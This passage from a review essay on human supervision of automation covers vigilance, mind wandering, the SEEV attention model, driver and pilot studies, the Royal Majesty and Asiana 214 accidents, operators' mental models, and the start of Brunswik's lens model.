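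The Air Force figures seem to contradict this, since working memory does better than attention control in every column. The sources differ most on multitasking. A correlation of 0.16 means that attention control accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people, but *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (Lee and Engle, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Burgoyne and colleagues in which it accounted for 75.6%. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from measurement. The studies that Brady and colleagues pooled asked people to rate their own attention, while Burgoyne's team tested it. Burgoyne's team also estimated what several tests had in common, which removes much of the noise in any single score and raises the percentage.

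Some researchers dispute that storage matters so little. Lee and Engle discuss several studies, including some by Buehner, Krumm and their colleagues, in which storage predicted reasoning and attention did not. They reply that Buehner's attention tests measured only how well people select relevant material, not how well they keep a goal in mind or resist interference. But they also cite a 2016 study by Redick and colleagues in which capacity and attention control together explained the link between working memory and multitasking, so storage may still contribute. Engle has argued for the importance of attention control since at least 1999, and much of the evidence for it comes from his collaborators.

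Attention control is probably the better predictor of who will cope with automation and other tasks at once. The four-item limit can still matter for monitoring, because correlations across people only reflect differences between them. A limit that nearly everyone shares would hold them all back but barely affect the correlations. The three-drone problem would be hard even for someone with excellent attention control.

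### Time on watch

People also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a recent review of occupational studies that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Among lifeguards, experience and working memory capacity affected the decline but did not eliminate it.

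The effect sizes in that review, measured as partial eta squared, were often above 0.70. Partial eta squared compares the effect of time only with the error left after the analysis sets aside other sources of variation, such as lasting differences between people. A modest decline can therefore produce a value above 0.70 if nearly everyone shows it. Sharpe and colleagues overstate the effect when they take these values to mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance.

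Sharpe and colleagues argue that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise much, though they concede that the evidence doesn't establish this. They also acknowledge arguments that laboratory findings do not always carry over to real work and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate. Many monitoring jobs differ from the classic laboratory watch-keeping task. Wohleber (2019), who studied 131 people operating several simulated drones, notes that such operators must switch between subtasks, with support from automation.

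There are two main explanations of the decrement. One is that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The other is that it is so dull that their minds wander. The first implies that a more demanding watch should produce a steeper decline, and the second that an easier one should. Gouraud and colleagues report evidence for both. Several studies have found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding, as the first explanation requires. But people's minds also wander more when a task is easy, monotonous or familiar, which the first explanation does not account for.

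Airline pilots' thoughts seem to wander when they have little to do. *What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) describes an experiment by Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Eighteen airline pilots, who averaged more than 11,000 flying hours, each flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Every two minutes, a researcher asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated to the flight. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers in total.

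The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the higher level, the flight computer worked out when to descend and slow down to meet the altitude and speed limits at two points on the route. Pilots who used it thought less about the task at hand and more about the rest of the flight, as designers of automation hope, but they did not think more about unrelated things. Unrelated thoughts made up about 30% of the total, roughly what other studies have found for waking life in general. They were more common when the flight complied with its limits, at either level of automation, and when the pilot was not entering anything into the automation. Gouraud and colleagues summarise the same experiment as showing more mind wandering at higher levels of automation when pilots were not interacting with it, but in Werfelman's account the higher level did not itself increase unrelated thoughts.

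This fits the mind-wandering account better than the exhaustion account, because the pilots' thoughts strayed when the work was going smoothly. It is still indirect evidence about the decrement, since the pilots chose their own level of automation and were questioned for only about 15 minutes per flight. Gouraud and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that mind-wandering also led people to forget to report as instructed, but forgetting a report is different from missing a rare signal. Werfelman also mentions a 2006 study by one of the two researchers, in which even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that came with automated navigation. If the pilots had lost track because they were exhausted, giving them more to do should not have helped.

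Other findings are compatible with either explanation. Tsukahara (2025) found that attention control predicted declines in accuracy as people sustained their attention. That could be because attention control is the resource that runs out, or because it keeps stray thoughts away. Sharpe and colleagues report that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decrement without abolishing it. This suggests that people become less alert, but the reason remains unclear. Both explanations may also be right. Werfelman cites research suggesting that mind-wandering can act as a rest and improve vigilance afterwards, so the mind of someone tired from monitoring might wander because they need a break.

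Mind wandering can interfere with every step of monitoring, including those after looking. Gouraud and colleagues describe reading studies in which people understood less, and reacted less to difficulties in the text, while their minds wandered. They also describe a theory by Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues that a person who takes in too little forms a poor picture of the situation, which gives them less reason to keep paying attention, so they take in even less. If that is right, someone monitoring an autopilot who has lost track of its goal will also find its display less interesting.

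## How expectations guide what monitors notice

A busy monitor has to choose where to look next, and mostly looks where something is likely to happen. Senders's models described this using only how fast each dial moves. But pilots also check slow instruments that matter to them, avoid turning their heads and glance at flashing lights, so later models have had to include more factors.

### Four influences on the next look

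The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have worked since 2001 on a model called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, software that simulates people at work in cockpits and similar settings. They give this formula for the chance that a person will look at an area of interest (AOI):

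P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters stand for properties of the display and its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person. Salience (S) runs from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. A display on which nothing is happening has no salience. Effort (EF) is the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) stands for how often something changes in that place, and the analyst sets it to none (0), low (0.333), moderate (0.666) or high (1). For value (V), the analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the display's relevance to it and adds the results.

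Expectancy covers only changes that a person cannot predict. In a steady descent the altimeter moves all the time, but at a constant rate, so Gore and his co-authors treat its expectancy as zero. An autopilot that flies smoothly makes many instruments predictable, so the pilot has less reason to look at them.

Suppose a pilot is looking at the navigation display and will look next at either the attitude indicator, which is moving in turbulence, or the mode display, a small strip of text that names the autopilot's current mode. The pilot has two equally important tasks (0.5 each), keeping the aircraft steady and keeping track of the autopilot. The attitude indicator is relevant only to the first task (0.6), and the mode display is relevant only to the second (0.8). These numbers, like the weights and angles below, are invented.

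| | Weight | Attitude indicator | Mode display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 1 | 0.2 (18 degrees away) | 0.3 (27 degrees away) |
| Expectancy | 1 | 1.0 (high) | 0.33 (low) |
| Value | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 1.10 | 0.43 |

The totals aren't true probabilities, since they can exceed one, but they can be converted to shares by dividing each by their sum. The attitude indicator then gets 72% of the looks and the mode display 28%, even though the mode display is worth more. If the mode stays the same for so long that its expectancy falls to zero, its share drops to about 8%. If the mode then changes and new letters simply replace the old ones, the share rises to only 21%. Flashing letters would raise it to 45%, still less than the attitude indicator gets. With a larger weight for salience, the flashing letters would draw more looks than the attitude indicator,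 so the accuracy of such a prediction depends on the weights the analyst chooses.

The model has predicted where pilots look with some success. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of small aircraft divided their viewing time, and for 75% in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. But its expectancy term measures how often events occur, not what the pilot believes. A pilot may ignore the mode display because it seldom changes, or because they have worked out that the autopilot can't change mode until the aircraft nears its target altitude. Eye movements could look exactly the same in both cases, even though the first pilot is relying on an expectation and the second on an explicit model of the autopilot.

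### Looking without noticing

People can look straight at something and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes the classic demonstration by Ulric Neisser. People watched a film of two teams passing a ball and counted the passes accurately, but most missed a woman who walked across the court with an umbrella. In a later driving-simulator study, David Strayer and colleagues found that drivers talking on a phone were as likely as others to look at roadside billboards but recognised fewer of them afterwards. Neither experiment isolates the effect of expectation, because counting passes and holding a conversation also use up attention.

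Drivers look away from the road more when the car steers and controls its own speed. Jalal Eddine and her co-authors found that drivers also remembered more of what they looked at. In their study, 27 people drove a simulated highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards each time. With automation they looked at an average of 5.8 billboards, compared with 4.2 by hand. In a surprise test afterwards they recognised 6.0, compared with 4.4. They recognised slightly more billboards than they had looked at, so a few answers must have been guesses or come from peripheral vision. Among the billboards they had looked at, the share they recognised was about 70% with automation and about half by hand.

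These drivers used their spare attention to look at billboards, while the share of time they spent looking at the road and mirrors fell from 65% to 42%. No hazard appeared in either drive, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed one.

### Watching the obstacle and waiting

Drivers who are watching the road may still leave the car to deal with a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each spent 30 minutes on a Swedish test track in a car that drove itself almost faultlessly, following another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved and revealed, about three seconds ahead, either a balloon shaped like a stationary car or a full garbage bag.

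In the first experiment, 30 people received only a general instruction to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six steered, but only one did so before the car began braking. At some point in the drive, 11 had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen people first read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. Another 60 were told during half an hour of training that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Everyone received reminders after looking away for too long, and half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

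| Preparation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to look | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training, reminders to look | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training, reminders to look and to hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders led drivers to watch the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who got them had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. But more than a quarter still crashed, and the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. One driver who crashed had expected the car to cope "because the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

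Victor and his co-authors conclude that these drivers were paying attention but predicted wrongly, though some of the detailed results fit this less neatly. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. Ten of the 21 who crashed also said they had not noticed the obstacle before the other car swerved, although it had been briefly visible from a bend more than ten seconds earlier, when their eyes were on the road. Inattentional blindness may therefore explain some of the crashes, or at least why those drivers had so little time to react.

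The timing of the drivers' actions is better evidence for a wrong prediction. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos of the same 76 people to compare drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle with those who reported low trust. Both groups typically showed surprise at about the same moment, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. The low-trust drivers steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before, a difference of some 16 metres at 70 km/h. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group, though 25 other high-trust drivers got past safely. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing or avoiding a crash could have influenced their ratings. Crashing could also have influenced the answers of the drivers who crashed, 95% of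 whom said they had expected the car to act.

Pipkorn and her co-authors explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) had applied to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and people act to reduce the difference between the prediction and what they sense. An obstacle growing larger in the windscreen alarms a driver who expects no help, but a driver who expects the car to brake also expects to see the obstacle grow just beforehand, and so becomes alarmed only when the car doesn't brake.

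Dick de Waard and colleagues reported such waiting in 1999. In their experiment, 20 people drove in a simulated automated highway system, where cars follow one another closely under computer control. In an emergency the automation failed, and drivers had to take control of the speed to avoid closing to within 0.1 metres of the vehicle ahead, but only half of them did so. Participants later rated this condition the riskiest, so they recognised the danger, at least in retrospect.

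Newer studies mostly find that automation delays action, but the reason is less clear. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare driving by hand with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard, but with it they made their first manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study by George Nasser and colleagues at Macquarie University, in which drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher with automation, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. This happened both with a car signalling a turn and with a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a sign, so surprise alone can't explain it.

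Something similar seems to happen on public roads. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a crash in December 2022 on a well-lit urban expressway. A car with Level 2 assistance approached a construction zone marked by cones, signs and the tail lights of an engineering vehicle. It braked and swerved too late and hit the engineering vehicle without warning the driver. The paper attributes the crash to over-reliance. That is plausible, but without a recording of the driver's gaze, it is hard to rule out that the driver was looking elsewhere.

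### The first failure

If expectation explains these late responses, people should do worst when automation fails for the first time and improve once they know that it can fail. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Half of Molloy and Parasuraman's participants missed an engine failure that is often cited as an example, but it happened only once, so it can't be compared with a later failure. Merlo and colleagues (2000) reported a first-failure effect with displays that point out targets, and Rovira and colleagues (2007) reported one with aids for a simulated military command task. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) did not find one among pilots whose display predicted the paths of other aircraft.

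Wickens and colleagues later pooled the results of 25 flight-simulator studies with unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Many of these events were not automation failures, so they test the effect of surprise more generally. The table gives the share of events that pilots missed.

| Where the event appeared | First surprise | Later surprises |
|---|---|---|
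| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

The overall difference comes from events outside the window, and some of it may not be due to expectation. More of the first-surprise studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel and tends to keep the pilot looking inside the cockpit. Pilots who had it missed 55% of first surprises outside, while those without it missed 33%. If only the pilots without it are compared, the gap between first surprises and later ones, 23% of which were missed, is about 10 percentage points instead of 27. Wickens and his co-authors were surprised to find no difference inside the cockpit, and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden one.

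They also tried to reproduce the miss rates with a version of SEEV that predicts noticing as well as looking. It simulates two fixations per second and counts an event as missed if no fixation lands on it within 7.5 seconds. They set expectancy to 0 for a first surprise and 0.2 for a later one. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73, though over only six conditions, and the model underestimated how much worse pilots did on first surprises outside. One explanation they offer is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, because the pilot may not have considered failure possible until then.

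Seeing one failure probably prepares people better for a similar failure than for a different one. In Victor's study, the 16 drivers who had read the manual saw their car drift into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Drivers who see their car leave its lane learn that its steering can fail, but they learn little about whether it will brake for a bag. By contrast, the people who caught most failures in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment had automation of varying reliability and met the same kind of failure repeatedly.

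### The Royal Majesty

For more than a day, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* assumed that its autopilot was steering by satellite (GPS) position when it was not. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. According to the 1997 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current, and showed the new mode only in small letters on its display. The autopilot continued to steer by the receiver's output. Some 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

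The officers checked the ship's position, but they plotted it from the same receiver the autopilot used. The plots were bound to match the planned route because the autopilot was steering to keep that receiver's readings on it. A separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge would have revealed the error, but no one compared the two.

On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was a different one that marked a wreck. The officer who relieved him never found the next buoy on the route, though he told the captain he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that the radar might have missed the buoy. Lookouts reported lights that didn't belong on the route, and then blue and white water ahead, but he held his course.

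An investigator who knows where the ship ended up can pick out the contrary signs more easily. Even so, the two buoys show how people can interpret evidence in ways that preserve their expectations. The officers read an ambiguous sign as confirmation, and one of them explained away a missing sign.

### Whether a model lay behind the prediction

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* predicted wrongly, but they may still have had an explicit model of their equipment. Someone who understood that the receiver supplies a position and the autopilot corrects the course towards the route would have made the same prediction if they wrongly believed that the receiver was still using satellites. Airline pilots have also looked at a mode display and failed to act on it, but in their case the fault may lie in what they know about the mode.

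The drivers' explanations are just as hard to classify. The one who mentioned the car's error-free record also pointed out that the obstacle was directly ahead and that the car had been braking for the vehicle in front all along. This driver may have carried an expectation over from one object to another, or may have had a crude explicit model in which the car brakes for anything in its path. Two other drivers said that such technology should handle the situation or was not ready for use, which is an opinion about what a manufacturer should sell and draws on neither the car's record nor its rules. Predictive processing doesn't settle the matter, because it attributes every prediction to a "generative model", which could be either knowledge of the rules or a habit formed over 30 minutes.

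The training results somewhat favor the view that drivers rely on expectation rather than an explicit model. People who rely on an explicit model should change their predictions when they learn a new rule. The 60 trained drivers had learned that the car would not detect objects on the road, but they still crashed 27% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had only read the manual. This is a weak test because the manual also covered the car's limits, one group had only 16 people, and some drivers took the training as much as two weeks before the drive. The training was also mostly a list of things the car could not do. A driver who remembered the list would still not know why a car that brakes for a moving vehicle should fail to brake for a stationary one, so could not work out what it would do about an obstacle that was not on the list.

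A stronger experiment would give all drivers the same half hour of faultless automated driving but teach two groups different mechanisms. One group might learn that the car's sensors miss stationary objects, and the other that they miss small ones. If drivers reason from the mechanism, the first group should reach for the wheel at a parked car and the second at a garbage bag blowing across the road. If they rely on the car's record, drivers in both groups should treat the two obstacles alike.

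## What operators know about how their systems work

An experiment like that would work only if drivers remembered the mechanism researchers had taught them. Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) gives reasons to doubt that people do. Norman gave people pocket calculators they were reasonably experienced with, watched them solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud, then asked how they thought the calculators worked. From this and from watching people use text editors, digital watches and cameras, he concluded that most people's knowledge of their devices is meagre, inconsistent and full of gaps. They forget the details of a device they haven't used for a while, confuse it with similar ones and have little ability to "run" a model of it in their heads.

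Calculator users made up for gaps in their knowledge by pressing the clear button before every new problem, often several times. Only one of the three kinds of calculator needed clearing, and people pressed the button even when they knew it was not always necessary. Always pressing it several times meant they didn't have to remember how the calculators differed. The habit helped less when a problem required clearing the display halfway through. One person was reluctant to do this, unsure whether the button would also erase the stored numbers.

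Norman also distinguished four things that are easy to confuse: the system itself, t; an accurate account of it, such as an engineer might give, C(t); the user's beliefs about it, M(t); and a researcher's description of those beliefs, C(M(t)). Only the last appears in a psychologist's results, and it may be tidier than the beliefs themselves.

Interviews may even produce the belief, as happened when Kempton pressed Bill about his parents' furnace. When Stephen Payne interviewed people about cash machines in 1991, they appeared to build their explanations in response to his questions instead of reporting ones they already had. In *Understanding Users*, Preece, Rogers and Sharp ask readers similar questions, such as what information is on the card. A customer sees only a magnetic strip, so has to guess from general knowledge of banking or from an analogy with another card. Preece and her co-authors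 offer no data, but they doubt that such answers reveal the knowledge people use at the machine. Most customers have no reason to wonder how it works until it does something odd, such as not giving them money.

Airline pilots have much more reason to know how their automation works, and they get formal training in it.

### A 747 that stays level

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) combined a simulated flight, eye tracking and a test of pilots' knowledge of how the automation behaves. Mumaw described the set-up in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk he gave when the analysis was just beginning. The 20 pilots, half of them captains, came from two US airlines and flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using real checklists, with an experimenter as the second pilot.

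One part of the flight depended on VNAV (vertical navigation), a function that manages climbs and descents. The flight computer calculates a vertical path for the trip, including the top of descent, the point where the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude. VNAV has several modes, and the mode display shows an abbreviation for the active one. In VNAV PTH (path), the aircraft follows the calculated path and can start down at the top of descent, but in VNAV ALT (altitude), it holds its altitude and flies past that point. The altimeter looks the same in both modes during cruise, so pilots have to read the mode display and know what the abbreviations mean to tell that VNAV ALT will lead to a missed descent.

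*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes an experiment in which the experimenters had the aircraft in VNAV ALT during the cruise. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that they had VNAV PTH before the top of descent. Nine others looked at the letters "VNAV ALT" and did nothing, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at them. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had not descended.

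Their surprise shows that they had predicted a descent. A pilot may have expected the aircraft to start down because it always has, or may have understood both modes but looked at the display without taking in which one it showed. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open. To choose between them, we would need to know whether each of the nine pilots who looked and did nothing could explain VNAV ALT in the test afterwards, and they don't report this. Sarter and her co-authors did conclude from the study as a whole that gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes contributed to the problems, along with displays that showed too little information.

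It is also unclear why the four pilots succeeded. They may have worked out what VNAV ALT would do, or they may have had a habit of checking for "PTH" before every descent.

At other points in the flight, the experimenters artificially changed the mode letters to see whether pilots would notice. To recognise a false mode, a pilot needs some idea of which mode the aircraft should be in, which the display can't supply. Across all these manipulations, very few of the pilots who looked at the wrong information corrected it.

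### Procedures without reasons

Mumaw, who worked for Boeing when he gave the talk, had already concluded that pilots learn "a limited repertoire of automation procedures" and lack a framework for reasoning about what the system will do. He based this on pilot surveys, interviews with instructors, earlier simulator studies, observations from the cockpit jump seat and accident reports. He blamed the way pilots learn. Courses for pilots moving to a new aircraft taught them how to carry out tasks, but not why the automation behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Airlines expected pilots to pick up the rest on the job, where they have no teacher, get little feedback about the system's state and see behaviour so complex that it can look inconsistent.

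If pilots did pick up the rest on the job, those with more flying hours should explain the automation better. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested this in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* by asking 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had surprised a crew. The 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable all explained the take-off event below, and half of them explained each of the others.

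| What the aircraft did | All explanations acceptable | No acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% | 9% |
| Ignored a new target altitude and kept climbing | 49% | 42% |
| Ignored a commanded turn just after take-off | 48% | 32% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | 29% | 58% |
| Missed the limits set for points on a VNAV descent | 21% | 61% |

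Captains had averaged about 10,900 flying hours and first officers about 2,400, and both groups had flown mostly in automated aircraft. Neither rank nor hours predicted who could explain the events. The kind of event mattered much more. A pilot steering by hand can also overshoot the radio beam by turning onto it too fast or too sharply, so explaining the first event takes no special knowledge of the automation. The next two depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flying. For example, once the system has begun to capture an altitude, it may stop responding to a new one. In the last two, the flight computer makes calculations from data the pilot can't easily see.

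The percentages are rough. Pilots had to answer even if an event didn't apply to their aircraft, which probably lowered their scores. But an answer that named the right cause counted as acceptable even if it didn't describe how that cause produced the behaviour, so some of the successful pilots may not have understood much about how the system worked either.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the flying pilot had turned off automatic speed control without realising it. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) sets out the sequence:

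1. The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected a mode called flight level change (FLCH) to descend faster.
2. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel, so FLCH started a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.
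5. The speed kept falling. The crew became aware of it at about 200 feet, but did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The pilot later told investigators that he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained speed, FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB attributed his error to a "faulty mental model" of the automation, meaning that he misunderstood what happens when a pilot overrides the throttles in FLCH.

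The crew were also busy. They had accepted an instruction to keep their speed up until five miles from the runway, which left them high and short of time to descend. It was the flying pilot's first visual approach in a 777 outside the simulator without an electronic glideslope, and he felt stressed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation. The instructor beside him was an experienced 777 captain but did not notice FLCH, probably because he was changing the flap setting. Both the flying pilot's lack of knowledge and the instructor's lack of attention contributed to the crew missing the mode.

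A gap in knowledge can also reduce how much attention a pilot pays to an instrument. A pilot who believes the autothrottle is maintaining the airspeed has less reason to check it, which would count as low expectancy in the SEEV model. Even a pilot who had never heard of HOLD could have seen the problem on the airspeed indicator. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of that indicator to a combination of expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and a single accident can't show how much each contributed.

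Training might have corrected the pilot's misunderstanding. In his talk 13 years earlier, Mumaw had used FLCH to illustrate the reference material that Boeing was preparing on its automation. The outline for each mode included why the mode exists, how it works and "how it can lead you into a trap". The material was for the 757 and 767, though Boeing was considering it for other models. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had both described the 777's systems inadequately.

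### What teaching the mechanism achieves

The starship panel experiments remain the clearest evidence that learning a mechanism helps. Kieras and Bovair found that people who had first learned how the panel worked picked up its procedures 28% faster than those who learned by rote. Over three later tests, the people who knew how it worked carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote group. In the second experiment, people had to discover the procedures for themselves. During the first two runs, 89% of the button presses by those who knew how the panel worked made sense given the other settings, compared with 50% for the rote group.

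Learning the model took about 19 minutes and saved about 13 minutes of training across the ten procedures, so someone who would only ever need those procedures under normal conditions could reasonably skip it. The model also led to more errors of one kind. The model group wrongly concluded that the device could not work, and so did not press the firing button, about 49 times, compared with about 15 times for the rote group. Knowing what the indicators meant may have made them too quick to decide that trying was pointless.

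Kieras concluded in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that knowledge of a device helps when people can infer the exact steps from it. Knowing the device's overall purpose or the principles behind it doesn't help in this way. His simulation predicted longer pauses before actions that required more inference, and people's response times supported this. The response times are unusually good evidence that people were reasoning from a mental model, because they don't depend on people's own accounts of what they were doing.

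Mauro and his co-authors similarly recommend that pilots know, for each mode, what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. This is much less than an engineer knows, but it would have been enough in both of the cases above. In those cases, the pilots needed to know that VNAV ALT keeps the aircraft at its altitude when it reaches the top of descent, and that HOLD does not control speed.

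But an aircraft is far more complicated than a panel with two accumulators, so the laboratory result may not carry over. *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* proposes that pilots also need to learn how to use what they know, by asking a question about the flight and working out where to find the evidence. Training did little to prevent crashes in the Volvo test-track study, but that study is not a fair test of the approach with drivers, because the training was a list of the car's limits, which falls short of Kieras's standard.

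### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who lack a working model of a system often don't know it. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

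People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. They may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing the mechanism behind it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a pilot who claims to understand VNAV may mean that they can program a descent.

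Most pilots in Mauro's study reported knowing a "moderate" or "large" amount about aircraft automation, and fewer than 5% said they knew little. Yet 61% of those who tried to explain the VNAV event did not give an acceptable explanation. This resembles the illusion but does not establish it, because the pilots rated their knowledge of automation in general and the researchers did not report a second rating after the explanations.

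Explanations from a machine may have a similar effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people saw explanations of an AI model's decisions. They felt they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow as AI answers become easier to get, because people mistake what they can look up for what they know. This is a plausible prediction, not an experimental result.

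*Understanding, fast and shallow* also reports that differences in memory performance associated with cognitive load predict who is prone to the illusion. But this correlation across people can't show that an individual pilot becomes more overconfident when radio traffic increases.

### Whether the model comes before the question

People are most likely to have an explicit model of an automated system if someone has taught them one, or if the system does a job they know how to do by hand. Thousands of hours of use seem to add surprisingly little. Whether people use the model depends partly on how much reasoning it takes. In Kieras and Bovair's starship panel study, the 18 people in the model group were tested a week after their training. When the booster's light was off, which meant that nothing further along could work, 13 of them took the available shortcut. When the main accumulator's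 light was off, the shortcut was to go straight to the other accumulator, and only five took it. Only two dealt correctly with the failed phaser bank, where they had to infer the failure from a light that was on. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people consult a model mainly when the answer is one easy step away.

Asking people for an explanation can lead them to build a model, as Payne's interviews suggest, or to discover that they don't have one, as Rozenblit and Keil found. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence about what operators know than a bad one. Someone who explains a mode correctly may have worked it out only when asked, but an operator who can't explain it on a questionnaire, with no aircraft to fly, is unlikely to work it out during a descent. Some pilots, though, might recognise a mode in the cockpit and still struggle to describe it on paper.

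Mumaw and Billman recommend combining several measures, including eye movements, what pilots say during the flight, what they do with the controls and what they know about the modes. Testing pilots' knowledge of VNAV ALT before the flight could prompt them to look out for it. Sarter and her co-authors avoided that problem by giving their test afterwards, but by then some pilots had just watched their aircraft fly past the top of descent, which gave them a reason to work out what VNAV ALT does.

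## Observable cues used in place of the decision process

People can judge an automated system by visible signs without knowing its rules. Someone who can't explain the autopilot mode VNAV ALT can still see that the aircraft hasn't started to descend, and someone who doesn't know how an AI agent writes code can still see the program crash. These judgements will be accurate if the signs correlate with good performance and the person gives each one about as much weight as it deserves.

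### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe such judgements, at first in visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a judge estimates a hidden property, such as tomorrow's weather or a job candidate's ability, by weighting visible cues that are imperfectly related to it. In a 1955 application, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

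A formula from the 1960s, the lens model equation, splits this kind of accuracy into parts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it as:

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

- ra, achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth.
- Re, predictability, is how closely the best weighting of the cues tracks the truth.
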